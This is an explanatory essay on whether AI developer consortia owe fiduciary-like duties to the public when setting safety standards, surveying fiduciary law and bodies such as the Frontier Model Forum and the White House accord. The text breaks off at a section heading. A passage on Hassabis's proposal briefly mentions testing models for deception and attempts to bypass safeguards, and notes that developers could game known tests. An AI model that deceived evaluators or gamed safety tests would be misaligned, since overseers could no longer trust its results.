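# Whether industry consortia owe fiduciary-like duties to the public on AI safety standards

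## What is a fiduciary duty, and what would a fiduciary-like duty to the public be?

A fiduciary is a person or body with discretionary power over someone else's interests, who must use that power for that person's benefit or for a set purpose. Trustees, company directors, lawyers and guardians are all fiduciaries. Industry groups ordinarily are not, because companies form them to advance their own interests and may lawfully do so. This distinction has become harder to draw in artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general models, increasingly write safety rules together and say that the rules protect everyone.

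In a hypothetical case, three leading developers sign an agreement to run the same test on each new model before releasing it, and not to release any model that scores above 50 out of 100. The test measures how much the model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. They tell the press that this threshold keeps the public safe. Only the three companies can vote on the threshold, and they can change it whenever they agree to.

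A lasting arrangement of this kind between competitors is a consortium, whether or not it is a separate legal entity, and its threshold is a safety standard. Non-members are all those whom the threshold affects but who have no vote on it: users, bystanders, smaller firms, people in other countries, and people not yet born. The three companies clearly have power over non-members, who will live with whatever is released at a score of 49, but it is much less clear that the companies hold that power on non-members' behalf.

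### The trustee and the director

The legal scholar Paul Miller defines a fiduciary relationship as one in which a person "exercises discretionary power over the significant practical interests of another" (quoted in Gordon Smith's 2013 review for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship). Theorists disagree about why such power should bring special duties, but much less about the familiar cases.

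Suppose a grandmother leaves a house and some money in trust for two grandchildren. The trustee can sell, lend or invest the property, but may not use it for her own benefit. The Vermont General Assembly's *Duties and Powers of Trustee*, a typical American trust statute, requires her to run the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries", the people for whom a fiduciary must act. If she buys the house herself, a grandchild can have a court undo the sale, even if she paid a fair price. The main exceptions are when the trust's terms allow the purchase, a court approves it or the grandchild consents. Even if the trust deed gives her "absolute" discretion, she must act in good faith and for the trust's purposes.

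A director runs a business for other people, under looser rules. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, directors owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide the state publishes, a court will not second-guess a decision that later looks unwise, so long as most directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith. If most directors had a conflict, they generally must prove the deal was entirely fair to the company.

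Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, attributes the difference to whether beneficiaries can leave. The beneficiaries of a family trust cannot, whereas a stockholder in a public company who distrusts the board can sell the shares. On that reasoning, non-members look more like trust beneficiaries than stockholders, because they have no similar way to end their exposure to a released model. The comparison is weak in one respect, though, because a trustee controls property that someone set aside for the beneficiaries, while the three developers control only their own products.

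### Care, loyalty and the threshold

The duty of care requires reasonable skill and attention. In Vermont, a trustee must act as a prudent person would, and a trustee with special expertise must use it. The duty of loyalty requires using the entrusted power for the beneficiary or the purpose, not for oneself. Sitkoff treats most other fiduciary duties as more specific rules that apply these two to recurring situations. For example, the duty of disclosure requires a trustee to tell beneficiaries the facts they need to protect their interests. The duty of impartiality applies when beneficiaries want different things, and requires due regard for each of them, though not necessarily equal shares. Non-members of a consortium would want very different things. A hospital may want a capable model this year, while someone who fears an engineered epidemic may want it held back for five years.

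The threshold of 50 could go wrong in two different ways. In one, the consortium's staff copy the number from an old paper and never check whether their testers can draw out everything a model can do. A model that scored 45 then turns out to be dangerous. Nobody gained from the mistake, but the members were careless, and if they owed non-members a duty of care, they breached it.

In the other version the staff do excellent work. They conclude that the evidence would support any threshold from 30 to 50, with 30 the safer choice. All three companies have models close to launch that score in the forties, so they vote for 50. A judge who looked only at care might find nothing wrong, because a competent and honest body could have picked the same number. The fault lies in the reason for picking it. If the members owed non-members loyalty, they breached it by choosing the threshold to spare themselves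 the cost of a delay. (A threshold that the members set carefully and honestly, and that still proves too high, breaches neither duty.)

The distinction between care and loyalty matters when reading judgments because duties of care are very common. Drivers, for example, owe one to pedestrians. Miller, in *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* (2013), notes that lawyers doubt whether care counts as a fiduciary duty, though nobody doubts that loyalty does. So a judgment that a standards body owed outsiders reasonable care would not show that it owed them loyalty. Delaware also enforces loyalty more strictly than care. Its courts typically step in over a lack of care only where directors were grossly negligent, and a company's charter may free directors from paying damages for careless decisions but never for disloyal ones.

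The duty of loyalty also prohibits more than self-enrichment. Miller divides its accepted core into a rule against conflicts between the fiduciary's interest and the beneficiary's, and a rule against acting for two parties whose interests conflict. The second rule would be a problem for the example consortium even if its delegates had no shares or bonuses at stake, because the people who cast its votes are presumably officers of the three companies and already owe those companies loyalty. Gold, in *The New Concept of Loyalty in Corporate Law* (2009), writes that since the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Stone v. Ritter*, directors can also be disloyal by acting in bad faith, even if they have no conflict of interest and mean to benefit the company.

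The example consortium would breach a trustee's full duty of loyalty before it picked any number, because every voter sells the products under test. A beneficiary's informed consent usually cures such a conflict, but nobody can give it for all non-members. A workable duty would probably have to be weaker. It could be a fiduciary-like duty, which has some features of loyalty but applies outside the recognised fiduciary relationships. Such a duty might require the three companies to disclose what each possible threshold would cost them, and bar a company from voting when its own launch depends on the result. The companies could still make money from their models, but they would breach this duty, unlike a duty of care, by voting for 50 because of the launches.

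### What a fiduciary has to give back

A fiduciary who breaches a duty may have to compensate the beneficiary for losses. A disloyal fiduciary may instead have to hand over the profit from the breach, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Damages for breach of trust*, a trustee owes whichever amount is greater.

The UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025) shows how severe the consequences of breaching a fiduciary duty can be. Three men who held positions of responsibility in a business exploited for themselves an opportunity that they should have pursued for the business. They made around $170m, according to Blackstone Chambers' note on the case (2025), and had to surrender it, less a 25 per cent allowance for their work. On appeal, they asked for a new test that would let a fiduciary keep a profit that he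 could also have made without any breach. All seven justices refused. Lord Briggs, for the majority, reasoned that such a profit belongs to the beneficiary from the moment it arises, and that the near certainty of losing it keeps fiduciaries from temptation. Two of the justices who agreed with the result saw the surrender of profits as a remedy for a wrong, whereas Lord Briggs saw it as part of the fiduciary's role.

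Sitkoff explains that compensation deters a breach only when the fiduciary stands to gain less than the beneficiary stands to lose. Suppose the threshold of 50 lets one developer launch six months early and earn an extra $300 million, and the people whom the model harms can prove losses of $20 million. The developer would still be $280 million ahead after paying compensation, but it would gain nothing from the breach if it had to surrender the profit.

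A lax safety threshold may harm nobody for years. Until it does, there is no loss to compensate, even though the threshold is profitable from the first day. A legal claim to that profit would need a claimant, and the public is not a single legal entity that could sue or receive the money. Charities raise a similar problem because they serve purposes more than named people, and under trust law a public official, the attorney general, has a role in enforcing their duties.

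### A duty to the public or a duty about the public

Many duties protect the public without being owed to it. In a recent example, stockholder James McRitchie sued Meta's directors. He argued that most of Meta's investors own shares in the whole market, so the directors should run the company for the good of the whole economy and stop profiting from harm to everyone else. Laster (2024), the judge in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to their own corporation and to its stockholders as investors in that one firm. A factory's owners can gain at their neighbours' expense if a dirtier process saves money and no law makes the factory pay for the pollution. Laster accepted that this happens and pointed to regulation and taxes as ways of dealing with it.

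Directors' duties can still require them to consider the public. According to Delaware's guide, the duty of loyalty forbids directors to break the law for profit and requires them to make good-faith efforts to see that the company complies with, for instance, environmental rules. Miller (2023) (a company-law scholar, not Paul Miller) describes the Delaware rule as allowing directors to weigh the interests of other groups only as a means to benefit stockholders. Directors owe these duties to the company and its investors, so a neighbour whose well the company has ruined cannot sue for breach of them.

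The three developers could have several duties of this sort at once. Each has presumably promised the other two that it will respect the threshold. Each board might have a duty to its own stockholders to consider the risk of a ruinous accident. A government that buys the models might write the test into its contracts. Non-members would benefit from these duties, but that alone would not entitle them to enforce one.

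The two kinds of duty differ in who can release the developers from them. If the developers owe the duty only to one another, they can drop the threshold by unanimous vote without wronging anyone, but if they owe it to the public, their own agreement is not enough to release them.

### Law, morality and reform

"Do AI consortia owe the public fiduciary duties?" can mean three things, and people who argue about it often switch between them. It can be a question about existing law, which statutes and judgments answer. It can be a moral question, which depends on things like promises, trust and vulnerability, regardless of what courts have held. Or it can be a proposal that legislators or courts create such a duty, in which case the likely effects matter most.

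Conduct can be morally wrong even where the law finds no fiduciary duty. *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) concerned car dealers who arranged loans for their customers, and the UK Supreme Court held that the dealers were salesmen acting in their own interests. According to a summary by One Essex Court, the barristers' chambers that acted for the winning lender, a dealer does not become a fiduciary because a customer trusts him or because he says he will recommend the best available finance. One can accept that as law and still think that a dealer who said this and then steered the customer to a worse loan behaved badly. The *Introduction for the Special Issue on Fiduciary Ethics* discusses fiduciary relationships in moral terms, tying them to the dependence of vulnerable people on those with special knowledge and power. That description fits non-members and frontier developers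 rather well.

Reformers start from the lack of a legal duty, which is not an argument against creating one and may be the reason to do so. Davis and Shaffer's *Theorizing Transnational Fiduciary Law* describes campaigners, scholars and international bodies invoking fiduciary duties against climate change, official corruption and technology companies' use of personal data, with some success in court on climate. It places the responsibilities of international standard-setting organisations at the frontier of the theory, which suggests that little about them is settled. But a moral duty does not automatically make a good legal one. If the threat of lawsuits led the three developers to drop their common threshold and test nothing, non-members could end up worse off.

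### The bodies that write standards

A standard is a written specification or rule that many parties agree to follow, such as the dimensions of a plug or the pressure at which a boiler's valve must open. Following it is usually voluntary until a contract or statute makes it compulsory. The organisations that write standards answer to very different parties.

A trade association is a body that the firms in an industry fund and govern. It serves them openly, through lobbying and publicity, and sometimes writes standards. A formal standards organisation relies more on procedure. A technical committee drafts a text, outsiders can comment, and the committee has to deal with objections and reach a consensus before publication. The International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies, is the best-known example. A self-regulatory organisation makes and enforces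 rules for its own industry, often under a government agency's supervision. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can fine or expel American brokerage firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

The example consortium resembles more than one of these types of organisation. Its members do the voting, as in a trade association, and a ban on releasing a finished model is as strict as the rules many self-regulatory organisations impose. But no agency supervises the three developers, and outsiders have no right to comment before the developers vote.

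## Which groups set shared AI safety standards, and whom do they say they act for?

No real AI consortium exactly matches the hypothetical one. As of early December 2026, frontier developers have not publicly agreed to withhold models that score above a common limit. Several belong to a trade body that documents good safety practice, and three are planning a stricter organisation with standards for testing and auditing. In autumn 2026, leading developers also signed a joint statement on safety at the White House and helped draft another at the invitation of King Charles III.

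### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is a member-funded non-profit with its own staff, and only companies that build and deploy frontier models can join. The founders planned an executive board to lead the Forum. They also planned an advisory board, with people from a range of backgrounds, which would help guide the Forum's priorities and could object to decisions but, being advisory, could not vote them down.

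The Forum mostly produces shared knowledge and cannot stop a member from releasing a model. Its staff publish reports on topics such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and in 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses and threats they find. Members and philanthropic donors have also put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research.

In their joint announcement, the founders promised to use their expertise "to benefit the entire AI ecosystem". This vague phrase presumably covers the start-ups and university laboratories that can reuse the Forum's reports, and perhaps people who use AI products, but it is hard to include bystanders who have never used one. The founders also wanted to support uses of AI that meet society's greatest challenges, such as early cancer detection. This aim comes closer to a claim about the public, but it concerns what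 AI might do for people and does not indicate how the Forum would weigh their safety against its members' costs.

### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a much more powerful body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to set up a self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight, much like the one for brokerage firms. The industry would probably provide most of the money to hire leading engineers and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify. Hassabis does not say how many seats these members would have, who would appoint them, or who would fill the other seats.

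The body would govern organisations whose models reached set thresholds on benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, that it had chosen. It would call these organisations "Frontier Labs". At first, the labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved effective, it would become compulsory, and developers could release a frontier model in the American market only if it passed. Models below the thresholds, from start-ups or universities for example, would be exempt.

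Reviewers would test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether it tries to bypass its safeguards, and whether it shows signs of deception. At first the body would write these tests in consultation with the labs and revise them perhaps every quarter. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to score well without making it safer. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

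Unlike the example consortium, this plan would eventually remove the test from developers' control, and a public agency would oversee the people who set the threshold. The plan would also affect companies well beyond its founders. A developer in France or China would have to pass the review to sell in America, even if it had no part in designing the review. A coordinated slowdown would affect still more people and organizations, such as a hospital that wants a more capable model this year.

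Hassabis ends by urging people to shape AI "for the benefit of all humanity", but here he expresses a hope for society in general, not a mandate for the board. He praises the board's technical focus and its support for both innovation and responsible behaviour. He gives it no rule for cases where innovation and safety conflict, or where a decision would benefit Americans but put people elsewhere at risk.

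### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By September the idea no longer included a federal role. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the largest developers were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies meant to create the body on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

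The three companies had first wanted a federal partner. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of The Information's story, adds that the draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further. Congress was also moving slowly, with elections due in November.

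The Standards Authority's founders asked for oversight and did not get it, which makes it harder to treat the body simply as a way of escaping regulation. But their request does not make the body any safer for non-members. The federal agency it was designed to work under was the part of the design that could have protected people with no vote, and the body may now start work without that agency.

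The same Chinese account gives the fullest description of what the authority would do. The authority would support testing by outside organisations before a model's release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing safety commitments, and accredit independent auditors. Accreditation may be the most delicate of these functions, because an organisation founded by three developers would decide who is qualified to audit them.

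The authority is best treated as a plan. Stan's article of 28 September, the newest reliable account of its status, describes it as still at the planning stage. Some reports describe it as already launched, but no reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December. Stan notes that the founders have not set out its enforcement powers. They also have not decided who may join or whether the authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubt that the center has the resources to keep up. Press reports on the plan do not cover how members would vote or who would fund the authority.

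The working group has also not settled who will fill the top posts. Its list included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The group had not yet formally approached everyone on the list. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's centre. An adviser who kept both positions would face the problem behind Miller's rule against acting for two parties with conflicting interests, at least when a decision affected OpenAI differently from its rivals.

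Meta and many open-source developers will probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would choose the benchmarks for judging this, so some people in the industry worry that it could become a barrier to entry, imposing rules that open-source developers had little chance to shape. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum also cautioned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding an organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

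The founders have not published a charter, so the authority has not yet named its beneficiaries. They could still write one that commits it to serving the public, or only its members.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a federal regulator, both signed.

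The accord is a joint statement and creates no organisation. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from breaking into computer systems.
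- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

Each company builds these layers for itself and chooses its own auditor. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which makes the accord a consortium rather than six similar promises, even though it has no office or legal personality. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, find little in the four layers beyond what the companies had already committed to, and suggest that the regular meetings may matter most. None of the published commitments gives anyone outside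 the six companies a seat at those meetings. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

The signatories of the White House AI accord said they meant to help people everywhere. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's opening aim, "a positive future for the American people and the world", and its later description of the controls as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". But the same opening sentence makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", so companies such as Google and Meta would each answer for their own models. It is less clear who would answer for a shared standard that turned out to be too weak, since each company could reply that it had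 followed the standard and was not solely responsible for it. Any duty that belonged to the group would have to cover failures of the standard itself.

Crowell & Moring also point out that the accord's signatories claim to speak for companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them, and far more companies deploy these models than train them. A bank that builds a customer service agent on someone else's model, for example, did not sign the accord, and the accord does not require it to comply. But the signatories expect that the accord's steps may one day become law, in which case six companies would have written the first draft of rules for thousands of others.

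The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, with SpaceX now in xAI's place. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. All of the deadlines concern what each company does internally, and none applies to the common standards that the six companies said they would establish together.

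Outsiders can be heard through the government's task force. Crowell & Moring report that the task force is to coordinate with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, and to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October. A consumer group could use that process to complain about a weak standard, but the companies could still adopt the standard.

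### The Dumfries House Principles

A broader group drafted the second joint statement. King Charles brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and confidential discussions followed. The participants came from government, universities and technology companies, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions of international problems, ran the process and published ten principles on 4 December. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch at Buckingham Palace.

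The AI principles have no organisation that anyone can join or fund, and nobody votes. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped to draft the principles, but that none has formally signed them or is required to report on progress. The principles are meant to supply values and limits against which people can judge their choices about AI. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

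The principles' stated purpose, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), is to ensure that AI "best serves human dignity and benefits societies". The environment is also a beneficiary. One principle gives developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which comes closer than anything in the White House accord to recognizing that a company may have to answer to people outside it. Other principles reserve decisions to kill or convict for humans and call for international agreement on red lines such as AI-assisted biological weapons.

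Another principle reads "technical power confers no right to govern". The planned Standards Authority fits badly with this, since its three founders would shape the rules for frontier AI because they build the most capable models. They could reply that their expertise is a reason to consult them and that somebody has to write the first tests. That is a fair argument for giving developers a large part in the work, but a weaker one for giving them all the votes. Freedom Bunker reports that Huang instead argued at the September meeting that responsibility for safe deployment lies with each company, not with a coordinated pause.

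The academics and officials who took part had more say than non-members have in the example consortium. But they took part by invitation, and the discussions were confidential, so nobody else could see a draft and object to it.

### Formal standards bodies

Formal standards organisations also work on AI, but they allocate votes differently. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. The European organisations CEN and CENELEC have another, JTC 21, whose standards support the EU's AI Act. National standards bodies, not companies, vote in both committees, and at ISO each country has one vote, whatever its size. An ISO draft generally needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter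 of all votes are against it.

Experts from the member countries write the drafts, and they need not work for a developer. James Gealy, for instance, leads standards work at SaferAI, a non-profit. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), Gealy edits an international standard on benchmarking language models and on red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). He also co-edits the European standard on AI risk management. In the example consortium, someone in his position could only send the three companies a letter.

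ISO and IEC state in their shared guide to terminology that standards should aim at "the promotion of optimum community benefits". This phrase is nearly as vague as the Frontier Model Forum's "ecosystem", but ISO and IEC back it with a formal procedure for comments and objections, which people can use through their national body.

The procedure is slow and favours large companies. Experts' employers usually pay for their time, so a large company can send several people while a charity struggles to send one. An ISO standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication, whereas Hassabis wants tests that change every few months. Developers can reasonably argue that a threshold chosen three years ago would be useless for today's models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes addressing the delay by working on standards along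 several tracks at once. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, would have a central role and keep the tracks consistent. If that worked, non-members would not have to choose between a fast process that only developers control and a slow one that is open to others.

Many developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their own policies for dealing with dangerous abilities in their models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these frameworks with international risk management standards and finds that they agree on some points and diverge on others. A consortium that merged its members' frameworks might therefore produce a different standard from the one a formal committee would have written.

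Formal standards carry particular weight in the EU. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A committee's wording can therefore affect people in many countries who have never heard of the committee.

### Claims, power and say

Non-members are most vulnerable when a body claims to act for them and has real power over them but gives them no part in its decisions, because they then depend entirely on how its members use that power. No existing arrangement between developers clearly meets all three conditions. The Standards Authority might, depending on what its founders put in the charter.

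| Body | Claim to act for the public | Power over outsiders | Outsiders' say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Weak: "the entire AI ecosystem" | Indirect, when other companies copy its practices | Advice at most, no vote |
| Hassabis's proposed body | Broad hope ("all humanity"), but no mandate for the board | Large once review is compulsory: control of access to the US market, and possibly a slowdown | Some board seats for independent experts and open-source developers, plus federal oversight |
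| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Unknown, as there is no published charter | Undecided, but could include accrediting auditors and defining which models need assessment | None reported |
| White House accord | Broad: "the American people and the world" | Slight now, larger if its terms become law | None at the companies' meetings; a government task force consults outside groups |
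| Dumfries House Principles | Broad: "human dignity" and "societies" | None directly | Invited academics and officials took part in confidential drafting |
| ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC | General: "optimum community benefits" | Considerable where laws or contracts rely on a standard | National bodies vote, and non-developers can draft and comment |

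## When does acting for others make someone a fiduciary?

Paul Miller's short definition of a fiduciary relationship is discretionary power over another person's significant practical interests. The three developers in the example consortium seem to fit it exactly, since they choose the threshold and few interests matter more than surviving an engineered epidemic. The founders of the planned Standards Authority could easily write into its charter that it acts for everyone's safety. If it also gained real power over what developers release, it too might seem to have everything a fiduciary needs.

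But Miller (2013), in *The Fiduciary Relationship*, means a narrower kind of power, one that a fiduciary gets from another person's legal standing. Other theorists look for a voluntary undertaking, dependence, or control over something valuable that belongs to someone else. The example consortium fails all of these legal tests for closely related reasons, but the result is different under a moral theory based on vulnerability.

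### An undertaking to act for someone else

The Australian judge James Edelman thinks that people become fiduciaries through an undertaking, which means voluntarily taking on a task for others. In *The Role of Status in the Law of Obligations*, Edelman (2013) treats an undertaking as a precondition for any fiduciary duty in equity, the branch of judge-made law from which trusts come. Whether someone has given an undertaking depends on how a reasonable person would understand their conduct, not on their private intentions. The undertaking can be part of a contract or a favour.

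A fiduciary must also have pledged to do the task in a particular way, which courts usually describe as acting in the other party's interests. Without this condition, the test would cover a plumber, who also undertakes tasks for other people. An Australian federal court, in a 2012 judgment that Edelman quotes, asked whether the undertaking would reasonably lead the other party to expect the fiduciary to act in that party's interests, even at the expense of the fiduciary's own.

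The example consortium clearly has discretion that affects other people, since its members could set the threshold at 30, 50 or 70, and their choice would make non-members more or less safe. It is less clear whether the members have taken on a task for non-members. They told the press that the threshold keeps the public safe, but a company that sells smoke alarms makes a similar claim, and nobody infers that it runs its business on behalf of the families who buy them. The consortium fails the last condition, because the three companies have never offered to disregard their own launches when they vote, and a reasonable person would not expect them to.

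The UK Supreme Court took a strict view of undertakings in *Hopcraft*, the 2025 case about car dealers who arranged loans. According to Exchange Chambers' *Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commission Payments in Car Finance Cases*, the court looked for a commitment by the fiduciary to set his own interests aside, and treated trust and vulnerability as results of a fiduciary relationship rather than its source. The court added that fiduciary duties are normally out of place in ordinary commerce, where they would distort the parties' bargain. This last point has less force in the consortium's case, because a bystander has no bargain with the three developers. But the bystander would still have to show that the developers had undertaken to set their own interests aside.

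Courts can sometimes infer an unstated undertaking. In *Roussy v Savage* (2019), a British Columbia case excerpted in Alexi's *What is the fiduciary obligation of an individual to perform certain services*, the judge said that support for the inference might come from professional norms, common industry practice, and whether one party induced the other to rely on its loyalty. Suppose the three developers had told legislators that a statute was unnecessary because they would always put safety before a launch, and the legislators had then shelved a bill. The developers would have invited reliance on their loyalty as well as on the quality of their test. This would support an implied undertaking much more strongly than a press statement would, though the legislators, rather than the public, would have relied on it. English judges seem more reluctant to make the inference. Conventus Law describes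 a judgment in which Mrs Justice Cockerill accepted that fiduciary duties can arise without an explicit undertaking but noted that another judge had called such cases "exceptional".

The old law of "common callings", which Edelman discusses, suggests that a person can make an undertaking to millions of strangers at once. An innkeeper who hung out a sign undertook to receive any traveller, and a traveller whom he turned away could sue him. A beneficiary doesn't have to know about the undertaking either, since a trustee can owe duties to people not yet born. So a claim under this test would not fail just because the public is so large or because most of its members have never heard of the threshold.

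But the innkeeper undertook only to serve everyone who could pay, and could still run the inn for his own profit. In a 1939 case on carriers, Justice Dixon of the High Court of Australia explained that a haulier who reserves the right to choose among customers has not made this general undertaking. The three developers have reserved the right to change the threshold whenever they agree to, and a court could well find that they have made no general undertaking either.

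If the developers did give a real undertaking, it might demand less of them than it first appears. Edelman doubts that a fiduciary must always act in the other party's best interests. He imagines a trustee who can divide a fund among three people as he sees fit and, after careful thought, gives it all to one of them. Unknown to the trustee, that person is a chronic gambler and soon loses everything. The payment benefited nobody, but the trustee may have done nothing wrong. Edelman would rather ask whether the fiduciary considered the other party's interests and excluded purposes unrelated to the task. On that view, the consortium would have to keep the launch dates out of its decision, but it would not have to find the threshold that is best for everybody, which may not exist.

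Conaglen (2013), in *Fiduciary duties and voluntary undertakings*, rejects Edelman's thesis that undertakings are the basis of fiduciary law. He argues that the law is better explained by the view that the duty of loyalty protects the performance of other duties the fiduciary already has. A non-member would then first have to show that the three developers owed her some ordinary duty, which could be just as hard as showing an undertaking. Miller agrees that fiduciaries have usually consented to their role, but he objects that parents owe loyalty to their children whether or not they consented, and that consent alone does not explain why the law requires loyalty from anyone.

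### Trust, dependence and vulnerability

Someone who has never read a trust deed may think that all this attention to undertakings misses the point. Patients depend on their doctors and cannot check their work, and that seems reason enough for doctors to be loyal. Frankel, in *Fiduciary duties*, an entry in a dictionary of law and economics, gives dependence a central place but adds several conditions. They amount roughly to this test:

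- One party provides a service that public policy encourages, and needs power over the other party or her property to provide it.
- The other party, whom Frankel calls the entrustor, hands over this power solely for the sake of the service.
- The entrustor cannot check the fiduciary's honesty, or the quality of the work, at a reasonable cost.
- Other protections, such as competition or insurance, are too weak to make up for this.

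The consortium easily meets the condition that its work be hard to check. A hospital cannot repeat a biological weapons test on every model it buys, and the developers would have good reasons not to publish the details. Frankel points out that the faults in some kinds of fiduciary work appear only years later, as when a lawyer drafts a defective will. The same is true of a threshold that is too high. Competition offers little protection to bystanders who buy no AI products, because they have no business to take elsewhere. There are also strong public policy reasons to encourage testing models for dangerous abilities.

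The handover is the difficult element, because nobody gave the three developers power so that they could provide this service. Frankel explains why the handover matters by pointing out that a person hoping to gain $5 would not entrust $100 to someone with a 50 per cent chance of stealing it. Fiduciary duties reduce that risk, so that people are willing to use money managers, lawyers and other specialists. A bystander never decided to entrust her safety to the consortium, so the law has no such decision to make less risky. People might accept AI products more readily if developers owed them loyalty, but that is a reason to create a duty and does not show that one exists.

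Non-members may be worse off than entrustors. In a 1983 article, Frankel contrasted fiduciary relations with what she called status relations, in which one party has a partial or complete monopoly over what the other needs. An entrustor can often choose among several fiduciaries and negotiate terms, while a dependant in a status relation generally has to defer to the stronger party, and the law sets only broad limits on how that party behaves. Non-members look more like dependants because they cannot choose a different threshold. They therefore need more protection than entrustors do, and the comparison with a lawyer's client is less exact.

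In moral philosophy, a handover may be unnecessary. Robert Goodin made the best-known argument for this in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argues that we have responsibilities to everyone who is vulnerable to our choices, which is far more people than we have ever made promises to. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a post on a global ethics blog, gives his central principle as the claim that we acquire special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that they depend on our choices or are specially vulnerable to us. *Professional Responsibilities*, from the same blog, applies the principle to doctors, lawyers and teachers, who often have to help their clients as well as avoid harming them.

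This principle applies to the consortium because non-members are vulnerable to its choice of threshold, whether or not the members ever promised them anything. The words "to the extent" make the members' responsibility depend on how vulnerable others are. If the three developers are the only ones who can build a model with some dangerous ability, everyone else depends heavily on their restraint. Their restraint protects people less if anyone can already download a similar model, so their special responsibility is smaller in that case.

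But a responsibility to protect people is not yet a duty of loyalty. Suppose two of the members outvote the third and lower the threshold to 30, purely to keep the third company's next model, which scores 45, off the market. Non-members are now safer, and someone who cared only about protecting the vulnerable would have little to complain about. Yet a fiduciary who used entrusted power in that way would be disloyal, because the motive was to hurt a rival. Goodin's argument therefore gives good support to a demanding moral duty to keep non-members safe, but much weaker support to a duty to vote for the right reasons.

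### A resource that belongs to someone else

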